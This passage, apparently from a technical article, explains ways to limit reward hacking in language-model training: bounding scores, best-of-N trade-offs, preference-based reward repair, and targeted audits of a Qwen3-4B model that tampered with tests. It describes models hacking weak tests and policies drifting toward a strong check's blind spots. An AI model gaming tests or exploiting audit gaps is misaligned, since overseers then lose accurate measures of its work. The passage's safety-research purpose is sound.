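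Developers can also limit the score itself. If all scores for a prompt lie within a range of R points, the formula for the optimal policy implies that no response becomes more than exp(R/β) times as common. With R = 2 and β = 1, exploits that start at 0.1% of responses can reach at most 0.74%. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000 and the limit is useless. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a reward can also distort it. For example, if a trading agent's reward stops falling once losses are large, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

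### The price of staying close

Limiting how common any response can become also limits good responses. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 sampling returns one at most 0.16% of the time, even with a perfect reward model.

The next table shows the trade-off for best-of-N when scores follow a bell curve and e is 0.1%:

| N | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Largest possible share of exploits |
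|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% |

Increasing the number of draws from 16 to 1,000 less than doubles the gain in proxy reward but multiplies the largest possible share of exploits by 40. Some of that gain may also be error.

Developers could make progress in stages by training a new policy to imitate the best-of-16 responses and using it as the next reference policy. But exploits could make up 1.6% of the new policy's responses, and another round of best-of-16 could raise that to about 23%. To restore the 1.6% bound, the auditor would need another 3,000 clean responses from the new policy and a judge who still recognised every exploit.

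### Correcting the proxy from comparisons

Staying close to a reference policy is less useful when that policy performs poorly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, let the policy move freely and correct the proxy when the results are bad. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
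2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with the reference policy's.
3. Learn a correction that makes the proxy agree with their preferences, and add it to the original proxy.

Many corrections usually fit the same preferences. The method tries to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranked the two behaviours correctly. Where it ranked them wrongly, the method lowers the reward for the worse behaviour instead of raising it for the better one. Nobody has to name the exploit, because people judge only which behaviour they prefer.

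Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. If it were worse, at least one comparison would have favoured the reference policy's behaviour, and the corrected reward would score that behaviour higher than the policy's own. This is impossible because the policy is optimal for the corrected reward.

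The proof assumes that people make no mistakes, that they judge each behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible, and that they compare everything the two policies might do. With a language model, they would have to compare every response that either policy could write. The researchers also prove a theorem about how quickly a variant of the method learns, but it requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, which an auditor looking for unknown exploits can't assume.

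They tested the method in four of the environments from *Correlated Proxies*, leaving out RLHF. It matched or beat every alternative and produced a better policy than the reference in all four. It did well even with a randomly initialised reference policy. However, each result is an average of only three runs. In the insulin environment, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

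A program generated all the preferences from the true reward, with some random noise, so the simulated person had no blind spots. A real person who believed an invented quotation might prefer the response that contained it, and the correction would then leave that exploit in place or strengthen it.

### Spending a limited budget of careful checks

Developers can't carefully check every response in a large training run, but they may be able to check some of them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for tasks with two automatic checks. A weak check, such as a test that the policy can tamper with, runs on every response. A strong check, such as the full set of real tests, runs on only some of the responses that pass the weak one. Any response that passes the weak check and fails the strong one counts as a hack, whatever trick it uses.

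Li and colleagues train with GRPO, which reinforces an exploit most strongly when few other responses to the same prompt pass. They therefore check the groups with the fewest passing responses first.

The penalty for a detected hack also matters. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode programming environment, a pass earns 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. Suppose a group contains 4 hacks and 12 ordinary failures. If the detected hacks also earn 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues give them −2.5 instead, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. This exactly reverses the training signal that the hacks would have produced if they had counted as passes, so it pushes the policy away from the hack.

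They started from a version of Qwen3-4B that hacked in about a quarter of its responses and trained it for another 40 steps, checking a third of the passing responses. The ranges cover three runs, except that the result without strong checks is an average:

| Strong checks | Share of hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Randomly chosen groups | 36–52% |
| Randomly chosen responses | 46–56% |
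| Groups with the fewest passes | Close to 0% |

Targeted checking also used about half as many strong checks as random checking, because fewer responses passed the weak check once hacking had stopped. But checking only a tenth of passing responses left hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, while checking a fifth brought it below 0.3%. In a second environment of arithmetic puzzles, targeted checks reduced hacking to 0.08%, compared with 50% for random groups in a single run.

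These results come from experiments on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and they don't provide a guarantee like the N·e bound. Li and colleagues began each run after hacking had emerged and did not test whether hacking returns in longer training.

They also assume that the strong check is reliable and that its mistakes don't depend on the policy. The same check measured the final hacking rates, so any exploit that passed both checks would count as correct work. Li and colleagues warn that if a strong check has blind spots, training would push the policy towards them. For instance, if neither check tests how a program handles an empty file, a policy could learn to write programs that crash on empty files, and the measured hacking rate would still be close to zero.
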